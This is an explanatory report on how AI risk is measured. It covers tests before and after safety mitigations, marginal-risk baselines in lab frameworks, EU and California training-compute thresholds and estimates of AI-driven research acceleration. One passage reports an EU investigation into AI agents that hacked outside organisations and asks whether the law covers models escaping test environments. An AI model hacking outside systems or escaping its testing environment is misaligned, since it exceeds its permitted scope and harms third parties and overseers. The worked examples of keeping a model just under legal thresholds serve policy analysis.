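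An investor comparing two developers therefore needs the Standard result, because the other figure alone would credit the model with some of the harness's work. A regulator who saw only the Standard result could make the opposite mistake and underestimate what the model can do with a better harness. ARC-AGI-3 isn't a safety test, but testers who measure hacking ability also have to choose a harness, and an attacker will use the best one available. If a safeguard applied at 80%, a model with Astra's two scores would fall below the threshold in one harness and well above it in the other.

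### Safeguards: tests before and after mitigations

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters and monitoring around them. A test before these mitigations measures what the model can do, and a test after them measures what people can get from it. The first result matters if somebody steals the model or gets past the mitigations. The second shows whether the mitigations work, at least against the kinds of attack the testers tried.

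*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, compared what developers had published about tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had reported results from before and after safety mitigations for its o1 model. Anthropic had reported only results before mitigations for Claude 3 and 3.5, from "low-refusal" versions that it did not clearly define. Google had reported only results after mitigations for Gemini 1.5. Alibaba had published basic tests after mitigations for Qwen-2.5, and DeepSeek had published no tests for R1. Meta said only that it had not detected meaningful help to malicious users from Llama 3.1.

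The researchers then tested four models themselves. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with questions about hazardous chemistry that were mild enough not to set off the models' filters. Next they rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to build a chemical weapon and counted how often each model complied. To show how a regulator might combine the two results, they chose thresholds of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which they stress are arbitrary.

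| Model | Questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with | Position against the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Above both |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% | Above for knowledge only |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% | Below both |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% | Below both |

o1 looks as dangerous as GPT-4o if judged only on knowledge, and as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro if judged only on compliance. Both results are needed to see that o1 was knowledgeable and that its safety depended on its safeguards, which made it important to protect the model from theft. The study's method is more useful than its findings about the four models, because the models are now old and answering chemistry questions is very different from building a weapon.

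OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra has a newer example. On an internal test of how safely models operate a computer, GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of 22.0% by itself and 4.3% with Auto-review, a safeguard that can block a model's actions. Astra's rates were 2.4% and 1.8%. Sol's failure rate was about nine times Astra's without the safeguard and a little over twice Astra's with it. A customer who always keeps Auto-review on would gain much less from switching to Astra than one who never uses it.

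The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But AISI tested the model without the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks. Someone who heard only the result might think any subscriber could now break into a company. A company's security staff, though, would be too relaxed if they heard only how the public version behaves, because guardrails can fail and other developers may release similar models without them.

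### Baseline: absolute and marginal risk

A developer with a complete set of test results still has to decide what to compare them with. Marginal risk, unlike absolute (total) risk, depends on the chosen baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at GovAI (2025) list several possible baselines, including what people can do themselves, the models available in some earlier year, the developer's previous model and a competitor's model. They consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, partly because the absolute risk of a rare catastrophe is hard to estimate.

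The choice of baseline can make a large risk look small. Suppose developers A and B have similar models, and the yearly chance of a serious attack depends on which of them people can use:

| Models available | Yearly chance of a serious attack |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0% |
| Only A's | 2.8% |
| Only B's | 2.8% |
| Both | 3.0% |

With both models available, the absolute risk is 3.0%. A's model adds 1.8 percentage points when compared with having neither model, but only 0.2 points when B's is already available. The same is true of B's model relative to A's. Together the models add 2.0 points, but the two developers' figures relative to each other add up to only 0.4, so the other 1.6 points appear in neither figure.

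By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and her co-authors found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The wording varied a good deal:

- **Anthropic** said that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It has since rewritten its policy.
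- **OpenAI** allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a highly capable model without comparable ones. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the competitor.
- **Google DeepMind** said that it might adjust its security levels if a model's capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security.
- **Meta** based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a particular threat.
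- **Microsoft** considered what a model added to existing tools, including models that anyone can download.
- **Amazon** asked whether a model gave material help beyond existing tools and public research, which might include other models.

The case for this baseline is that strict safeguards on one model do little good if attackers can simply use another. Safeguards also take money and time, which puts a careful developer at a disadvantage. But a developer can rarely verify how capable a competitor's model is or how well its safeguards work, and it benefits from concluding that the other model is riskier. Some harms, such as damage to users' mental health, probably grow with the number of people using unsafe models, so a second unsafe model adds to them even if it is no more capable than the first. And if every developer accepts a small increase in risk over the others, the increases can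 add up to a total that nobody approved. Williams and her co-authors note that the same reasoning would sound odd in aviation, where an airline could hardly ask to relax its safety measures because more passengers had died on a competitor's flights.

The 0.2-point figure is relevant to a manager at A who is deciding whether to release a model after B has released one. The absolute risk alone would make the release look far more consequential than it is, since most of that risk exists whatever A does. A legislator who received only the 0.2 would underestimate the risk that a law could address. A law can bind both A and B, so it should be based on the 2.0 points that their models add together.

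## Training compute as a fixed legal threshold

Test scores depend on the harness, the scoring rule and the safeguards, so lawmakers in the European Union and California chose an official metric that doesn't come from a test, training compute. This is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). As the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, the EU's AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The Act's main threshold is 10²⁵ operations, or ten trillion trillion, and California's is 10²⁶.

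For many large language models, a developer can estimate training compute with the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Austrian regulator RTR arrived at the same figure, according to the German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. A developer can also multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The two methods use different records, so a developer can check one against the other.

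The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) concede that training compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. But it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily, even before training starts, because they have to reserve the chips in advance. A developer also can't lower this number by testing its model carelessly, as it can lower a score on a test of dangerous capabilities.

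### How the EU threshold works

The Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk specific to the most capable models that could do damage on a large scale. Their developers must test for these risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The law decides which models belong in this class in several steps, set out in the European Commission's *Article 51* and explained in the guidelines:

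1. **Presumption.** If a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities" and puts it in the class.
2. **Notification.** The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will. It gives its estimate to two significant figures and explains its method. If its plans already put the model over the line, it must notify before training is complete.
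3. **Contest.** The developer may argue that its model is an exception. It can submit benchmark results, for example, to show that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones.
4. **Designation.** The Commission can put a model below the line in the class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data and the training compute, as Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* sets out. Others include benchmark results and the number of users.
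5. **Amendment.** The Commission can change the threshold itself, or add benchmarks to it, through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation.

The law uses a split metric, in which a fixed number starts the process and broader evidence can then correct the result in either direction. Designation follows the one-way rule described earlier because it only adds duties, but a successful challenge breaks that rule by removing duties that the official metric triggered.

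The contest procedure has protections that a voluntary framework lacks. The Commission decides, and the developer must prove its case and keep meeting its duties while it waits for an answer. The developer can't win by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks that somebody has to manage. If the Commission accepts the developer's case and the facts later change substantially, the developer must notify the Commission again.

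A developer has the extra duties as soon as its model crosses 10²⁵ floating-point operations. If the Commission designates a model below that threshold, the duties begin only when it informs the developer. A dangerous model below the threshold could therefore be on sale for months before anyone has to assess its systemic risks.

### California's version

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts. Developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million have further duties, including publishing a safety framework.

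Llama 3 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which is above the European threshold and well below the Californian one. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the European procedures for contesting a model's classification or designating a model below the threshold, so a model's training compute determines whether the law covers it. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. California's rule is therefore more predictable than Europe's, but it has no quick way to deal with a model whose training compute is a poor guide to its risk.

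### Has the Commission used its powers?

The Commission has not used its power to amend the threshold. On 27 July 2026, after a package of amendments to the Act, Article 51 still had the original 10²⁵. There is no confirmed case of the Commission designating a model below the threshold.

The European Commission has been discussing a change to the threshold for more than a year. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). By April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts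 and governments had urged one. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) added that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

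*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that in October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. One question is whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Training compute doesn't settle this, even for a model far over 10²⁵ FLOP, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research and development before release.

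### A model just under the line

Suppose a company plans a model with 200 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens of training data. The formula gives 6 × 200 billion × 8 trillion = 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, 4% below the European threshold. The company doesn't have to notify the Commission, but it must track the total as training continues.

It may be uncertain whether the model is under the threshold. Suppose it was trained on 10,000 chips for 28 days, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips averaged 40% of that speed, the total is 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations. If they averaged 45%, it is 10.8 × 10²⁴, which is over the threshold. The guidelines accept any method that the developer honestly believes is accurate to within 30%. A reported total of 9.6 × 10²⁴ could therefore correspond to a true total of up to 12.5 × 10²⁴, and a company with two defensible estimates has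 a reason to prefer the lower one. The company has to document its assumptions, but if it sends no notification, it will normally show them to the Commission only if asked.

The company and its customers can then make the model more capable in several ways, and the guidelines treat these very differently:

| What happens | What counts | Official total |
|---|---|---|
| The company adds reinforcement learning that takes 10% as much computation as the original training | All of it | 10.6 × 10²⁴, over the line |
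| The company instead trains the model on 7.5 trillion tokens, 0.3 trillion of them written by its own trillion-parameter model | The training (9.0 × 10²⁴) and the writing (0.6 × 10²⁴), but not the training of the larger model | 9.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Customers let the finished model work 100 times as long on each answer | None of the extra work | 9.6 × 10²⁴ |
| A second company trains the finished model further with 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations | The extra training doesn't make the second company responsible for the model | 9.6 × 10²⁴ for the first company |

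The second row shows distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on the output of a larger one. If the larger model was trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 12 times the smaller model's official total. The Commission has a reason to exclude those operations, since otherwise even a tiny model's total would include all the compute used to train the larger one. But the rule also lets a company transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one while adding little to the smaller model's official total.

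The guidelines count the computation used to generate synthetic training data, including data the company discards, but exclude it if the data is publicly accessible. If the larger model wrote twice as much text and the company threw half away, the total would rise to 10.2 × 10²⁴. If the company published the text, the total would fall to 9.0 × 10²⁴, even though the model would be the same.

A training compute threshold doesn't measure how much computation a model uses after release or account for a better harness. GPT-6 Astra's training compute was the same for both of its ARC-AGI-3 scores.

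Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. In the example, the original model took 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, so the limit is 3.2 × 10²⁴, and the second company stays just below it at 3.1 × 10²⁴. Training the modified model took 12.7 × 10²⁴ operations in total, yet neither company's share exceeds 10²⁵. If the second company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit for a model outside the systemic-risk class is only about 3.3 × 10²², and the company would be responsible for its version.

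The guidelines also exclude computation for safety tests, for research that only teaches staff better methods, and for auxiliary models such as those that grade answers during reinforcement learning. The guidelines aren't binding on developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### Avoidance and technical change

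Most of these steps have an ordinary commercial purpose. Companies distil models because smaller ones are cheaper to run, and customers pay for longer reasoning because it gives better answers. A low training compute figure is therefore weak evidence that a developer was trying to avoid the law.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a less capable model released five months before it. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI getting more from extra computation in the later stages of training, where models learn to reason, than from a larger initial run. It expected the drop to be temporary. But any threshold between the two models' totals would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one, without any attempt by OpenAI to avoid it.

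Deliberate avoidance might instead show up as a company cutting a planned training run from 11 × 10²⁴ to 9.6 × 10²⁴ after reading the law, or as an unusual number of models with totals just under 10²⁵. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could look for such a cluster because it can request technical documents, including details of training compute, from developers below the threshold. Many open-source models are exempt from the duty to provide these documents, so its data would be incomplete.

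The Commission can designate an individual model if a company shrinks it to escape the rules. But if the whole industry gets more capability from each operation, designating models one by one will be slow, and the Commission would do better to change the threshold or add another test.

### Keep the number or replace it?

The European Commission can't decide whether to raise or lower the threshold without deciding what it is for. According to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the 10²⁵ figure was meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were developing. If that is still the aim, the threshold should rise as ordinary models pass it, but it may have to fall if the aim is to cover every model that could help someone cause a catastrophe. For example, if the compute needed for a given dangerous ability halved every year, an ability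 that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take only 1.25 × 10²⁴ in 2026, an eighth of the threshold.

The Act mostly takes the first view, since it defines high-impact capabilities as ones that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. This suits developers with limited resources, but a model doesn't become harmless when a better one comes out.

The case for keeping a compute threshold is that it settles the first formal question early and with little effort. In Europe, developers can also contest the classification of a model above the threshold, so errors there can be corrected. This depends on the Commission having enough staff to hear their arguments, which will be harder with tens of models above the threshold than with a handful.

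A capability threshold would track risk more closely than a compute threshold. It could cover a model that can do dangerous things despite using little training compute, and exempt one that used a lot but can't. But someone would have to choose the test, the harness and how much effort to put into testing, and a developer could only forecast the result before training. A capability test therefore seems better suited to deciding which safeguards a model needs than whether the law should cover its developer.

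A third option is to base duties on the company. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes combining this with a compute threshold. The rules would cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that has little revenue yet. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. The framework adds that it may make sense to introduce a capability threshold over time, because the compute needed for dangerous models may fall.

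In the distillation example, the company has already trained a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If it is rich enough, Anthropic's framework would cover it as a developer, however small its next model is. This removes much of the benefit of keeping one model just under the compute threshold. But a small company that distils somebody else's model could stay outside the framework even if the result were dangerous. The framework partly addresses this by asking large developers to watch for unauthorised distillation and report it. Covering a dangerous model from a small company would still require a power like the Commission's to designate a particular model, which the framework lacks.

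## How AI research acceleration is measured: one official threshold and several estimates

The pace of AI research is much harder to measure than training compute, which a developer can add up from its own records, but Anthropic has built an official metric on it. The company worries that models able to do AI research could speed up AI progress so much that every other danger would develop very quickly, and its policy describes the point at which this would call for far stronger safeguards. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic said it had not reached that point. The same year, it also reported that its researchers thought AI had made them four times as productive, that its engineers were each merging eight times as much code as before, and that Claude was leading a quarter of its AI research. A reader could easily take any of these figures as proof that progress had already doubled.

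### What counts as doubled progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is met if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost.

The second is for AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. One baseline is the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. Anthropic counts progress as sustained only if it lasted at least three model generations, so a single lucky release doesn't raise the baseline. If progress doubled only because the company bought more chips or hired more people, the threshold would not apply.

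In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power to train their models, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit. Together these are worth a 9-fold increase in computing power with the old algorithms. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, which is a scale-up of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. An 18-fold scale-up, twice the normal 9-fold, would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace, because ln 18 / ln 9 = 1.32.

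If computing power still only triples in this example, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold improvement, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year. Doubling overall progress through automation alone would therefore mean tripling the pace of research on algorithms.

Tripling each researcher's productivity would not be enough to triple that pace, because researchers test most ideas by running experiments, which need chips. A team that designs and codes its experiments twice as fast but has the same chips will spend more of its time waiting for results. This is why Anthropic doesn't assume that progress doubles when researchers' productivity does.

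The company's other figures all measure something short of the rate of progress, or measure it for a single model:

| Figure | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Staff are twice as productive | February 2026 | Median answer of 16 employees, about Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Staff produce four times as much | March 2026 | Median answer of 130 employees, about Claude Mythos Preview |
| Mythos Preview brought about six months of progress in two | April 2026 | Anthropic's internal index of test scores |
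| Engineers merge eight times as much code | Second quarter of 2026 | Count of lines per engineer per day |
| Claude leads 26% of AI research | August 2026 | Claude's ratings of tasks in the company's work records |

### The February survey and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low, because Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to do all the research. The company's automated tests gave this conclusion little support, as most of them had saturated. On one set of research tasks, the model scored 0.613, just over the limit of 0.6 that Anthropic had set. Above that limit, the tasks could not rule out that a model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher.

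Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6, with up to three months of improvements to the software around it, would have a better than even chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher. The company reported that none of them thought so. They cited the model's inability to manage a vague task for a week and its poor sense of the company's priorities.

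METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in the survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1%, so even a unanimous result could not establish that the risk was very low. Anthropic also told staff on the form that it would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and in the key table it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might nudge people to play down the model's abilities.

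Five of the 16 respondents had initially chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it received only summaries of the conversations. But following up only on the alarming answers biases a survey even if each conversation is fair, just as rechecking only a model's high scores biases a test.

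One of the five never directly said the model fell short. Anthropic counted that person with the rest, reasoning that they "clearly" had a different question in mind. METR objected that the accurate result was 15 people who put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one who had not answered the question. It treated the miscount as a significant issue only in the first of its two reviews.

METR's most important criticism was that the survey asked whether AI could replace researchers and largely missed the other way of crossing the threshold, which is to greatly speed up research. AI that can't replace a researcher could still do this, for example by writing all the code, running all the experiments and analysing the results while people choose the direction.

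METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating an important field of research. It added that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Most of the outside evidence came after the model's release, so a manager deciding whether to release the next model would not have similar evidence about that model.

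METR recommended that future surveys use a larger sample and neutral wording, and that they either add an option for chances below 1% or let people give any percentage. It also suggested that Anthropic report figures that would give earlier warning, such as the efficiency of its algorithms over time and its spending on research.

### What "four times as productive" could mean

The 16 employees also estimated how much more productive Opus 4.6 made them. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice as productive. A month later, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. The median respondent estimated producing around four times as much as they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the true figure was probably somewhat lower but finds the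 overall claim plausible.

People are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The models have improved a great deal since then, and Anthropic's staff have far more practice with them, so the staff's error may well be smaller. But the trial is a reason to distrust any survey that relies on people's own estimates of their speedup.

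It is also unclear what the respondents were estimating. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, distinguishes several meanings of uplift. In the strongest sense, 4x uplift means that AI is as valuable to a company as having staff who do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without it. In a weaker sense, it means that the company would have needed four times as long to do last week's work without AI. The weaker claim can be true when the stronger one is far from true, because last week's work may include dozens of charts and tools that nobody would have bothered to make by hand.

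Greenblatt's own guess was that Mythos Preview made staff about 1.55 times as fast in the strong sense, though he had little confidence in the number. He thought employees who had looked at the question carefully would also give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he learned the true figure was 4, he would expect AI to fully automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four years.

Anthropic also asked 18 researchers whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level colleague. Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one thought it already could and four gave it a 50% chance after three months of work on its software, whereas nobody had thought this possible for Opus 4.6. But the Opus 4.6 figure was zero only after Anthropic followed up with respondents. The two small surveys show no increase when both are compared before any follow-up, since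 five of 16 people (31%) chose something above the lowest answer for Opus 4.6 and five of 18 (28%) did for Mythos Preview. Anthropic suspected that the Mythos Preview figure would also fall after discussion.

### From eight times the code to the pace of progress

The amount of code engineers produce is easier to measure than their productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged (added to the company's shared codebase) eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. By May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code staff merged. Anthropic cautions that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The company has also described the baseline as 2021–2025, which isn't quite the same as 2024, because output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and began to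 climb in 2025.

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the eightfold rise to estimate researcher uplift. The assumptions and conclusion are his own, and he notes that others at METR disagree. Claude checked his mathematics, but no other human did.

Kwa divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else, such as reading, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. He combines them with the Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists often use for output that depends on more than one input:

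uplift = (growth in code)^β × (growth in other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and assumes that AI does not help with other work. The uplift is then 8^0.5 × 1^0.5, or about 2.83.

The result is sensitive to β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. The uplift is 2 (the cube root of 8) if that share was a third, and 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa acknowledges this uncertainty and says a more thorough analysis should vary the share.

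He did test another assumption, about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If it does so badly, researchers would respond to faster coding by spending less time on it, so AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive for total code output to rise eightfold. The time saved goes into other work, and the uplift is 2.75. If extra code is a good replacement for other work, researchers spend most of their day coding, a speed-up of less than five times explains the eightfold rise, and the uplift is 2.91. The effects of the coding speed-up and the share of time spent coding nearly cancel out when output has risen by a factor close to *e*², or 7.4, so Kwa was somewhat lucky that the observed figure was 8.

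The estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI speeds up routine code much more than important code. Some of the extra code may also be barely useful. Kwa says people at METR now have AI build things they would never have written by hand, like a chart of all the dependencies between a project's tasks. But AI probably helps with more than code. If it made the non-coding half of the work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise to 3.22. Kwa's overall guess is about 2.5.

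He converts uplift into research speed using a formula from Greenblatt, in which speed depends on labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. If compute is unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the speed would take an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5.

All these numbers would be lower if AI writes longer code than a person does for the same job. If it uses twice as many lines, an eightfold rise in lines is only a fourfold rise in useful code. METR's trial gives a rough measure of this effect. The ten developers who did tasks both with and without AI wrote code an estimated 1.83 times as long with AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. The table applies these values to Kwa's basic formula. Its last column adds a correction from Greenblatt, who attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't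 directly affect.

| Length of AI code compared with human code | Growth in useful code | Researcher uplift | Speed of algorithmic research | Speed of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 8.0 | 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| 1.22 times | 6.6 | 2.56 | 1.68 | 1.45 |
| 1.83 times | 4.4 | 2.09 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 2.57 times | 3.1 | 1.76 | 1.37 | 1.24 |

Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth, because he doesn't think newer models are much wordier than those of late 2025. AI was already writing most of the code at the end of 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level. It then rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8.0 times in the one after.

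The last column matters for the official threshold. Kwa compares the speed of research with Anthropic's factor of two, but the threshold refers to progress in AI capabilities, which also depends on the size of training runs. With Greenblatt's correction, algorithmic research has to become 2.5 times as fast for overall progress to double, since ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2. Estimates of the uplift needed to double progress differ widely:

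| Estimate | Uplift needed |
|---|---|
| Kwa | About 3.5 |
| Greenblatt | About 5.3 |
| Model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as Greenblatt understands it | About 8 |
| Anthropic, in its system card for Mythos Preview | About 40 |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's statement that doubling progress in this way would take uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". At the time, its staff were reporting a fourfold uplift. Greenblatt is very sceptical, because he thinks a 40-fold uplift would speed up progress by much more than a factor of two. Anthropic may only have meant that its survey result would have to reach 40, which would reflect the survey more than the research. Greenblatt asked the company to publish its model or let an outsider review it.

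Greenblatt's own number is very uncertain. He considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and over that range the uplift needed to double progress falls from 21 to 3.7. Narrowing this range would take evidence on how much research slows down when computing power is short. A better count of code would help little.

### The share of research that Claude leads

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a new measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does the whole task without a person. At AL3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At AL4, the level Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

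Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks gathered from its internal messages and documents for July 2026. It sorted the tasks into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the narrowest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

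Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The figure is good evidence that Anthropic is handing more work to AI, but a share of work doesn't measure speed. If the 26% were a share of staff time, and AI reduced that time to zero without helping with anything else, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. If people spent as long supervising those tasks as they once spent doing them, research would go no faster. The much larger amount of work at AL3 could add a lot or a little to the speedup.

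The index also depends on Claude's judgement of its own role. A model that tends to overrate AI's contribution would make the index too high, but the trend would be less distorted if the same model rated every month in the same way. The trend is more useful than the level because it shows movement towards the threshold, which a yes-or-no finding can't. The index rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which shows that Anthropic is moving quickly towards the threshold's first condition, which is that AI could replace a company's entire research staff.

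### Two versions of one capabilities index

If AI is speeding up progress, new models should improve faster than the old trend. One way to check is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into a single score that keeps rising after models have reached the top of any one test. Anthropic calculates its own version, which includes internal benchmarks. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview results, points out that Anthropic's scores therefore aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

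The two versions seemed to give different results for Mythos Preview. Todd found that the model represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version, but was on the trend that had held since 2024 on a chart using Epoch's scale. His best guess was that Anthropic's version gives more weight to coding and to long tasks that a model does by itself, while Epoch's gives more weight to mathematics.

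A reader of Todd's article offered a simpler explanation. Epoch had not published a score for Mythos Preview, so whoever made the second chart converted Anthropic's own results to Epoch's scale to compare the model with OpenAI's and Google's. Both charts therefore used the same data but compared the model with different predecessors. Anthropic had been behind its competitors on the index, and a company that catches up makes a large jump over its own earlier models without speeding up progress in the field as a whole.

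This matters for the threshold because Anthropic refers only to progress in "AI aggregate capabilities", without naming an index. Six months of progress in two months is three times the normal rate, which would be well over the threshold if it lasted and if automation had caused it. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, gave some reason to doubt that the rate would last. Its system card put it only 1.0 point above Anthropic's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend. But Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so its score is weak evidence of how fast the best models were improving.

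Todd thought the most likely explanations for the jump were chance and an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was a much larger model. Anthropic also attributed the gains to causes other than AI-accelerated research, but one of its arguments was weak. It reasoned that even if AI had caused the jump, the AI responsible would have been an earlier model, not the one it was assessing. Greenblatt replied that if a weaker model had already sped up research that much, a stronger one should be expected to speed it up more.

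In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for the next generation, said that the model's research abilities were on the expected trendline. The company added that METR's testing was consistent with this.

### What the official threshold leaves out

Anthropic has since repeated that it has not crossed the threshold. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic said the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers and did not meet the condition for dramatic acceleration. In its August risk report, the company said AI had significantly sped up its research but that it did not believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

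The eightfold rise in code is compatible with these findings. After a moderate discount for wordiness, it implies that researchers get about twice as much done and that AI progress is about 1.3 times as fast. Even a true fourfold uplift would make progress only about 1.75 times as fast in Greenblatt's model. The 26% figure is a share of tasks and doesn't contradict these estimates.

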